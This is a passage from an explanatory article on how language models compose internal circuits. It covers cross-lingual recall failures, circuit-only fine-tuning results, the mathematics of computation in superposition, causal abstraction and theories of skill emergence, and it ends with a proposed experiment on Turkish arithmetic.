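Harrasse and colleagues found a similar problem with antonyms. In their model trained on 90% English text, the Arabic prompt for the opposite of "men" did not activate a group of features for men and women that was active in most other languages. The group was active in Arabic when English made up only half of the training text. Where models failed, features for copying "men" tended to dominate. Strengthening the men-and-women features and suppressing the copying features produced the right answer, but the team tried strengths of up to 30 to find one that worked. The missing features are therefore enough to change the answer, but how strong they would need to be in normal operation remains largely unclear.

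### Chains that take a wrong turn

A model has more chances to fail on questions with several steps. In *Bridging the Language Gap* (AAAI 2026), Sun, Huang and colleagues translated the two-step questions of Biran and colleagues into seven languages and studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model from Alibaba. The model answered "Washington" when asked in English for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship, but "Toronto" when asked in Italian.

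The team traced circuits of neurons and attention heads for 100 questions. Many of the important neurons were the same across languages, including one that responds to the United States and another to Washington, D.C. Of the ten most important heads in each of English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic, seven were common to all four. Disabling the 40 most important heads, or 50 of the neurons, reduced accuracy to almost zero, whereas disabling random ones had little effect.

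Sun and colleagues argue that the model has the facts but its attention heads fail to direct the reasoning to them. In the Anna Faris example, one head attended to information about America when the question was in English, but to information about Canada when it was in Italian. When the team strengthened the "America" neurons and suppressed the "Canada" neurons, the model answered the Italian question with "Washington".

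This repair shows that the second step can work in Italian when the first step supplies the right country. It does not show that the head caused the error, because the team changed the neurons rather than where the head attended. Toronto is also not the capital of Canada, so choosing the wrong country can't fully explain the original answer. The model answered only 23% of the test questions correctly in English, so many of its failures in other languages may not be language problems.

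Other evidence suggests that hidden chains are weaker in low-resource languages. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) cut off models' written reasoning before it was complete. On school mathematics problems, the models could often still give the answer in English or Chinese, but much less often in Swahili. Models with 32 billion parameters did better than those with 7 billion in all languages, but the gap remained. Because the test measures only behaviour, it cannot show whether the models have trouble reading the Swahili problem or passing results between steps.

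### Answers that do not become words

When Llama found the English answer but still made a recall error, it could often translate that answer if asked. Lu and colleagues gave the model these English answers and asked for translations, and it got 56.1% right. Both recall and translation relied on MLP layers 22 to 27 to turn the English answer into the target language, but the average similarity of the neurons' activity between the two tasks was only 0.5. The model seemed to use a less effective route during recall than when it was asked to translate.

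The team calculated the difference between its average activity on translation prompts and on recall prompts:

$$\Delta = \bar{h}_{\text{translation}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}$$

They added this vector at layer 21 while the model was answering factual questions. In cases where the English answer had appeared, the share of correct final answers rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. The gains were largest in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Using both this vector and the one for retrieval raised overall accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. This is the clearest causal evidence of a failure at the last stage, but it comes from one small model.

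How often this stage causes the failure probably depends on the task. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that failed translation inside the model causes a large share of poor output in other languages. It tested two models on translating single words into 36 languages, which requires little problem-solving before the model has to produce the word. Factual recall gives the model more chances to fail before this stage, because it must first retrieve the fact.

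Harrasse and colleagues also point to the last stage. They trained their balanced model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and compared its features before and after. The largest changes were in the late layers, where the changed features became stronger and promoted words in the target language more. The team concludes that these features had been too weak. That is plausible, but late layers affect the output most directly, so further training may change them most even if the original problem was elsewhere.

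### Tuning only the circuit

If a few components cause the failures, training only those components should help. Sun and colleagues trained the 40 most important heads on 2,000 Japanese questions that the model had answered correctly in English but not in Japanese. Average accuracy across eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%. Japanese improved most, from 10.0% to 20.3%, and every other language improved at least slightly. Training the whole model left the average almost unchanged and reduced English accuracy from 23.0% to 12.3%.

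The transfer to other languages suggests that the heads do something useful in all of them, but it is weaker evidence for the routing explanation than it first appears. Training the 100 *least* important heads still produced about two thirds of the gain, raising the average to 17.6%. English also improved by 4.4 points, more than any language except Japanese, so the average gap between English and the other seven languages grew from 8.8 to 10.0 points. Tuning seems to have made the model better at these questions in general, rather than repairing a fault specific to other languages.

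Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, used a similar method to adapt Llama 3.2 1B to classify sentiment in four languages spoken in Indonesia: Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau. They first used Indonesian examples to find a circuit of about 63 of the model's 512 attention heads. Disabling it reduced accuracy by 53% in Indonesian and by 17–43% in the other four languages, considerably more than disabling random heads outside it. The model depended on the circuit least in Buginese, the language in which it did worst. This resembles the pattern in arithmetic, although accuracy also has less room to fall when it starts low.

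The team then trained only these heads, along with the small set of weights that rescale the residual stream, on 25 to 100 examples in one of the four languages. They compared this with training other parts of the model:

| Part trained | Sentiment, four languages | Sentiment, Indonesian | Emotion, Indonesian | Topic, Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 73.5% | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Circuit | 54.4% | 69.5% | 40.2% | 69.3% |
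| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6% | 70.3% | 36.1% | 64.3% |
| Whole model | 55.3% | 62.4% | 6.1% | 12.2% |

Training random heads gave about four fifths of the improvement that training the circuit did. In a 3-billion-parameter version of the model, the two were equal, at 58.7%. Circuit training improved accuracy most in Javanese and Minangkabau but slightly reduced it in Acehnese.

Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that training can either edit the existing mechanism or make spare heads do similar work. If so, a successful repair does not show which component was at fault. In the smaller model, the main advantage of training only the circuit, rather than the whole model, was less damage to other abilities. Training the whole model gave slightly better results in the four languages but almost destroyed the model's ability to classify emotions and topics in Indonesian.

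## What a theory of composition would have to explain

Researchers can often explain afterwards why a model combined two abilities or failed to, but they can rarely predict it. Circuit overlap, for example, helps predict which models can do sums in words, but de Varda and colleagues have no theory of why. A theory of composition would need at least four things:

1. A definition of a circuit that does not depend on how researchers look for it.
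2. A condition for when one circuit can use another circuit's output.
3. An account of why training produces shared circuits rather than separate ones.
4. Predictions of which combinations will work even though they never appeared in training.

### What counts as the same circuit

The components in a published circuit depend partly on the prompts, the extraction method and even how the software breaks ties. Many circuits consist of features, and Sharkey and colleagues write that a feature still has no satisfying formal definition. They add that attempts to base the field on theories of causality have not yet identified a standard set of parts to study.

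One option is to define a circuit by what it does. Two sets of components would count as the same circuit if either could replace the other, over a stated range of inputs, without changing the output. By this definition, the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for rare and common words would mostly be one circuit, despite their low overlap. Whether two circuits count as the same would still depend on the range of inputs, since they can be interchangeable on short sentences but not on long ones.

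### When one circuit can read another's output

Suppose the residual stream at some position is a sum of features:

$$x = \sum_i a_i f_i$$

Each $f_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $a_i$ is the feature's strength, which is 0 when the feature is inactive. A later component that needs feature $k$ can take the dot product of the stream with $f_k$:

$$f_k \cdot x = a_k + \sum_{i \neq k} a_i\,(f_i \cdot f_k)$$

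The first term is the signal, and the rest is interference from other active features. In $d$ dimensions, the dot product of two random directions has mean 0 and variance $1/d$. If $s$ other features are active at strength 1, the variances sum to $s/d$, so the interference has a typical size of $\sqrt{s/d}$. With 100 other active features in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.16 of the signal.

This figure depends on how many features are active, not on how many the model has stored. But the number stored matters when a component has to decide whether a feature is active at all, because every inactive feature also gets a noisy reading. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the model has stored a million features, a fixed threshold gives these errors:

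| Threshold | Inactive features above it, out of a million | Active features below it, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 690 | Fewer than 1 |
| 0.7 | About 4 | About 3 |
| 0.8 | Fewer than 1 | About 10 |

At a threshold of 0.5, false alarms outnumber real features by almost seven to one. A trained model may do better, for example by using perpendicular directions for features that often occur together. It may do worse if related features, such as those for Texas and California, point in similar directions.

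Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, turned this idea into a definition. If $y_k$ is 1 when feature $k$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the model represents the feature with interference $\varepsilon$ if there is a read-out direction $r_k$ such that

$$|r_k \cdot x - y_k| < \varepsilon$$

on every input. When two features meet this condition with a small enough $\varepsilon$, an MLP layer can read both and compute whether both are present, or at least one.

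A successful probe for a feature doesn't guarantee that the next layer can use that feature. Suppose the reading for Texas is always at least 0.501 when Texas is present and at most 0.499 when it is absent. A probe could classify every input correctly, but the gap may be too small for the next layer to use. Hänni and colleagues prove that there are features that a probe can separate perfectly but whose combination no MLP layer can make separable. They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all pairwise combinations of its inputs readable, so a probe can find a combination that the model has never learned to use.

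One circuit can use another's output only if it reads that output with less error than it can tolerate, on every input where the two have to work together. The output must also be available in an early enough layer, attention must carry it to the right position, and the circuit reading it must have learned to use it. In the model that Wang, Yue and colleagues trained on invented facts, for example, the upper layers received the intermediate entity but had no copy of the second fact.

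### How errors build up

If each step in a chain passes on the noise it receives and adds new noise of the same size, the total noise after $n$ steps is about $0.16\sqrt{n}$ times the signal, which is half the signal after ten steps. If each step instead doubles the noise it receives before adding its own, the noise is larger than the signal by the fourth step.

Thresholds can prevent this when a feature is either on or off. Given a reading $r$, two neurons can compute

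$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2r - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2r - 1.5)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The result is exactly 0 when $r$ is below 0.25 and exactly 1 when it is above 0.75, so errors smaller than 0.25 disappear. Larger errors get through, at least in part. This method also can't restore a graded quantity, such as the rough size of a sum, because it has no way to tell a small error from a real difference.

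A model with more features than neurons can't use two neurons to clean up each feature. Hänni and colleagues designed an error-correction layer that cleans many features at once, in superposition. A network that alternates these layers with layers that compute can carry out logical circuits with about $d^{1.5}$ values per layer using $d$ neurons per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. Small changes to GPT-2 Small's activations barely affect its output, which Hänni and colleagues call weak evidence of error correction.

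### Computing more functions than there are neurons

Detecting every pair of 1,000 features takes 499,500 neurons if each pair has its own. Hänni and colleagues found a method that needs far fewer, in which each neuron responds when at least two features from a random subset are active. To check whether Texas and "capital" are both present, a later component averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both. The average is reliable as long as few features are active at a time. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a construction for detecting a chosen set of pairs. It needs roughly as many neurons as the square root of the number of pairs, times a logarithm, which is close to the minimum the paper proves necessary.

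These are designs, and training might not find them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a simple function to each of 100 inputs. With the usual squared error, the network learned to do this for half of the inputs and ignored the rest. When training penalised the fourth power of the error, which gives large mistakes more weight, it learned to do this for all 100 about equally well.

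The network gave each input a "codeword" of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. The codeword identified the input. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activity onto the neurons of another, the output always corresponded to the second input. Codewords designed by hand worked almost as well as the learned ones, with a loss only 12% higher than the trained network's, so it seems to matter little which neurons serve which input. This is a warning for studies of overlap, since two functions can share neurons just because the network has too few to give each its own. But language models are trained with a different loss, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a different kind of solution, with dense circuits, in a toy network that computes the AND of pairs of inputs.

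Networks with one layer of computation also avoid the hardest part of the problem. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) worked out how to fit many small multi-layer circuits into one large network. Active circuits leak into inactive ones, and from the second layer onward this leakage returns to the active circuits as noise. An earlier version of the framework, Bushnaq and Mendel's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), had mistakes in its treatment of how errors accumulate over several layers. In the corrected version, inactive circuits must ignore small inputs, and the number of circuits that fit is roughly

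$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

where $D$ is the number of neurons per layer in the large network, $d$ is the number in each small circuit, and $z$ is the number of circuits active at once. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. With 4,096 neurons per layer, circuits of 16 neurons per layer and 10 active at once, it gives about 655 circuits, compared with 256 if each circuit had its own neurons. With 20 active at once, it gives only 164, so superposition would have no advantage.

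The number of features a network can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of circuits it can run grows only with the square of its width. A model may therefore represent far more concepts than it has circuits to process them. This would favour reusing circuits across concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that training finds a shared solution.

### Several circuits in one layer

An MLP layer adds a single vector to the residual stream, even if several circuits contributed to it. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) introduces a way to find circuits within a layer. The method searches for a small set of neurons whose combined output depends on one intermediate value, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

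One experiment removed circuits from a small model that had learned two arithmetic tasks. Both tasks need the remainder of one number after division by 29, and each also needs a remainder that the other does not. Removing the circuit for the shared remainder reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 4%. Removing the circuit for the remainder that only the first task needs left 3% accuracy on that task and 28% on the other. Removing the corresponding circuit for the second task left 5% accuracy on that task and 48% on the first. The model therefore uses one circuit for both tasks and keeps the other two partly separate.

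Lepori and colleagues could remove these values but not replace one with another, because it is unknown how several circuits within a layer combine to form the layer's update. Part of the difficulty is that a neuron's response to two circuits is not the sum of its responses to each. If one circuit contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes −1, the neuron outputs 1, but it would output 2 with the first circuit alone and 0 with the second alone. A researcher therefore cannot isolate one circuit's share of the output and replace it. Separate neurons for each circuit would avoid this problem, but computation in superposition depends on circuits sharing neurons.

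### Why training would join circuits

Chaining facts takes less storage than memorising every combination, but this does not explain how training reaches a shared solution one small change at a time.

Exoo and colleagues analyzed a simplified version of their model that looks up a variable's value and adds a number to it. They assumed that the model can already add and that each assigned number already carries information about its variable. Under these assumptions, they proved that the first training update on problems with one variable mostly strengthens the link between the variable in the sum and the number assigned to it. This happens because the training signal passes through the addition mechanism, which gives the right answer only when it receives the right number. A working circuit can therefore help training connect new inputs to it.

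The proof assumes that the circuits on both sides of the link already exist. The full model shows how a new combination can fail. Until about step 14,500 of training, it could not solve sums with the variable b in second place, where it had never seen b. It could already add, but the position that produces the answer attended less to b than to other variables. Accuracy rose as this link improved. In another run, a different variable in the other position lagged behind, so predicting such failures may require looking inside the particular model.

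### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, is the most developed way to state that a network implements an algorithm. Let $L$ be the network, $H$ the proposed algorithm, and $\tau$ a map that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. $H$ is a causal abstraction of $L$ if

$$\tau\big(L_{\mathrm{do}(z)}\big) = H_{\mathrm{do}(\tau(z))}$$

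for every intervention $z$ in an agreed set. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. In the Dallas example, the algorithm has a variable for the state. Replacing Texas with California in the algorithm gives Sacramento, and the matching change inside Claude 3.5 Haiku gave Sacramento too.

This is close to a definition of a circuit that doesn't depend on a search method, because it tests the algorithm rather than a list of components. But it requires a complete hypothesis about how the variables interact, and Lepori and colleagues consider it impossible to form one for most real tasks, including language modelling. It also describes a trained model, so it doesn't explain why training produced the algorithm.

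A more basic objection is that the definition becomes trivial if $\tau$ can be any function. A complicated enough map can do the computation itself, making almost any network appear to implement almost any algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved a version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They also used such maps to match language models with random weights perfectly to an algorithm for indirect object identification, a task those models can't do.

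The usual remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. This works only if we have good reason to think the model's own variables are simple in that sense. The limit on interference provides such a reason, because a variable should count as part of the mechanism only if later components can read it accurately enough to use it.

### How skills accumulate and combine

Other theories are less about mechanisms than about which abilities a model will have. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the quanta hypothesis, that a model's abilities consist of discrete units called quanta and that the model learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the $k$-th most common quantum is useful on a share of texts proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, then after the model has learned $n$ quanta, the loss it could still remove is roughly proportional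 to $n^{-\alpha}$. This explains how a model's average performance can improve smoothly even if it learns each quantum suddenly.

The quantization hypothesis predicts the order in which skills appear, but doesn't explain much about how they combine. A model that never sees sums in Turkish during training should never learn to do them if "sums in Turkish" is a single quantum, but it might if sums and Turkish are separate quanta. The theory doesn't specify which division is right. In *On the Creation of Narrow AI* (2025), Michaud and colleagues later found that some skills depend on simpler ones, so a network may need broad training to learn a narrow skill. They also found that skills were often not confined to a set of components that researchers could cleanly keep or remove. Quanta may still exist, but these findings make it harder to equate each one with a circuit.

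*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) addresses combinations by treating each text as requiring a random set of skills. If a model makes few errors overall, it can't be bad at many skills, because each skill appears in so many texts. The same argument applies to sets of skills. When the avoidable loss falls by a factor of $k$, the theory gives the same guarantee for sets of $k$ skills as it gave for single skills before the drop. A thousand skills make more than 8 trillion sets of five, far too many for training to cover thoroughly, so success on random sets would be evidence that the model really combines skills.

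Their theory explains how a model could get better at combinations without training aimed at them. But it describes only averages and gives no mechanism, so it can't predict which combinations will fail. Its assumption of random mixing is also doubtful for languages. Advanced physics and Buginese, for instance, appear together much less often than their separate frequencies would suggest.

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied image generators that had to combine shapes, colours and sizes. The ability to produce new combinations appeared suddenly, which they explain by saying that it depends on the product of the abilities involved. For example, a model that gets each of five independent steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task 59% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds 95% of the time. Small improvements in each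 part can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability.

This fits the questions that chain two or three facts, where accuracy fell by a similar proportion with each extra link. It fits the two-step arithmetic problems of Wang, Hu and colleagues less well, because the model solved only about an eighth as many as the product predicted. A better formula might include a factor for the link between the steps:

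$$P = p_1\, p_2\, c$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates on each step, and $c$ is the chance that the second step can use the first step's result. In the arithmetic example, $c$ would be about 0.12, although harder numbers could also explain part of the shortfall. Okawa and colleagues' theory does not explain what determines $c$. Noise in the reading, the order of the layers and attention between positions are natural candidates.

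### Are circuits the wrong unit?

Researchers may be looking for regularities at the wrong level. Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, attention heads and layers are not natural units, partly because a representation can be spread across several of them. Trained features have problems too, since they depend on the data used to train them and can be inaccurate. When researchers inserted a set of 16 million features into GPT-4, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much computing power. The geometric arrangement of features may also be meaningful, and a list of features leaves it out.

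Links between features can also mislead. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* divided a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct links between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest direct link from the token "IN" to an output favoured "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text. Removing the 70% of links with the least effect on the output barely increased the loss, which suggests that many of the links do nothing useful. But the helpful links still outnumbered the parameters, so removing the useless ones did not reveal a small, simple circuit.

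One reply is to keep looking for mechanisms but change the unit of analysis. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's parameters, rather than its activity, into components. The components must add up to the original network, and the method looks for components that are simple and uses as few as possible for any one input. Researchers then don't have to decide in advance whether a mechanism belongs to a head, a layer or a set of neurons.

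Another reply is that an imperfect unit can still support accurate predictions. An English signal for "plural" changed verbs in Spanish sentences, which would be surprising if the circuit were only a by-product of the method. But that experiment supports only one signal and the components that read it, and is much weaker evidence that whole models divide neatly into circuits. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their own view of computation could turn out to be badly confused. If another unit predicted new combinations better than circuits do, it would be a strong candidate to replace them.

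### An experiment on which the theories disagree

To compare the theories, researchers could train models on several skills in several languages but withhold some combinations. For example, five skills, including sums written in words, and five languages, including Turkish, would give 25 combinations. The researchers would withhold five of these, so that each skill and each language is missing from one combination. If they withheld Turkish sums, the models would still see Turkish number words, Turkish text about other subjects and sums in the other languages. The researchers would also train models on all 25 combinations to see how well a model of that size can do.

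At regular points in training, the researchers would measure how well the model adds in the other languages, understands Turkish numbers and writes them. They would then predict its accuracy on Turkish sums before testing it. Suppose the three success rates are 95%, 90% and 90%:

| Theory | Prediction for sums in Turkish words |
|---|---|
| Multiplied success rates | About 77% |
| Quanta, with Turkish sums as one unit | Close to zero throughout training |
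| Quanta, with sums and Turkish as separate units | Success soon after the model has learned both |
| Arora and Goyal's theory | Average accuracy on the withheld combinations rises as the loss falls; no specific figure for Turkish sums |
| Limits on interference | Success only if the addition circuit can read Turkish numbers accurately enough, even if all three rates are high |
| Special-purpose rules | Failure, except on problems that resemble familiar ones |

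Causal abstraction suggests a test of the mechanism, though it does not predict an accuracy. If the model represents "forty-four" as the same variable in English and Turkish, replacing its value in a Turkish sum with one from an English sum should change the answer to match the new value.

Researchers would learn the most from a model that has all the separate abilities needed for Turkish sums but still fails at them. While the model processes a Turkish sum, they could insert its representations of the numbers from an English prompt at the point where the addition circuit reads them. If the model then gives the right answer in Turkish, addition and output both work, and the fault is in how the Turkish numbers reach the circuit. If it adds correctly but writes the wrong word, the fault is at the output. If a model can already do Turkish sums, disabling its English addition circuit would test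 whether it relies on the same circuit for Turkish or a separate one.

The withheld examples would also have to be absent from the ordinary training text, including sums on Turkish web pages. Translation is harder to exclude, because a model might convert the Turkish numbers into English, add them and translate the answer back. That would also be composition, but through a different sequence of steps. Comparing several languages and repeating the training with different random starting values would show whether the theory predicts the failures each time.
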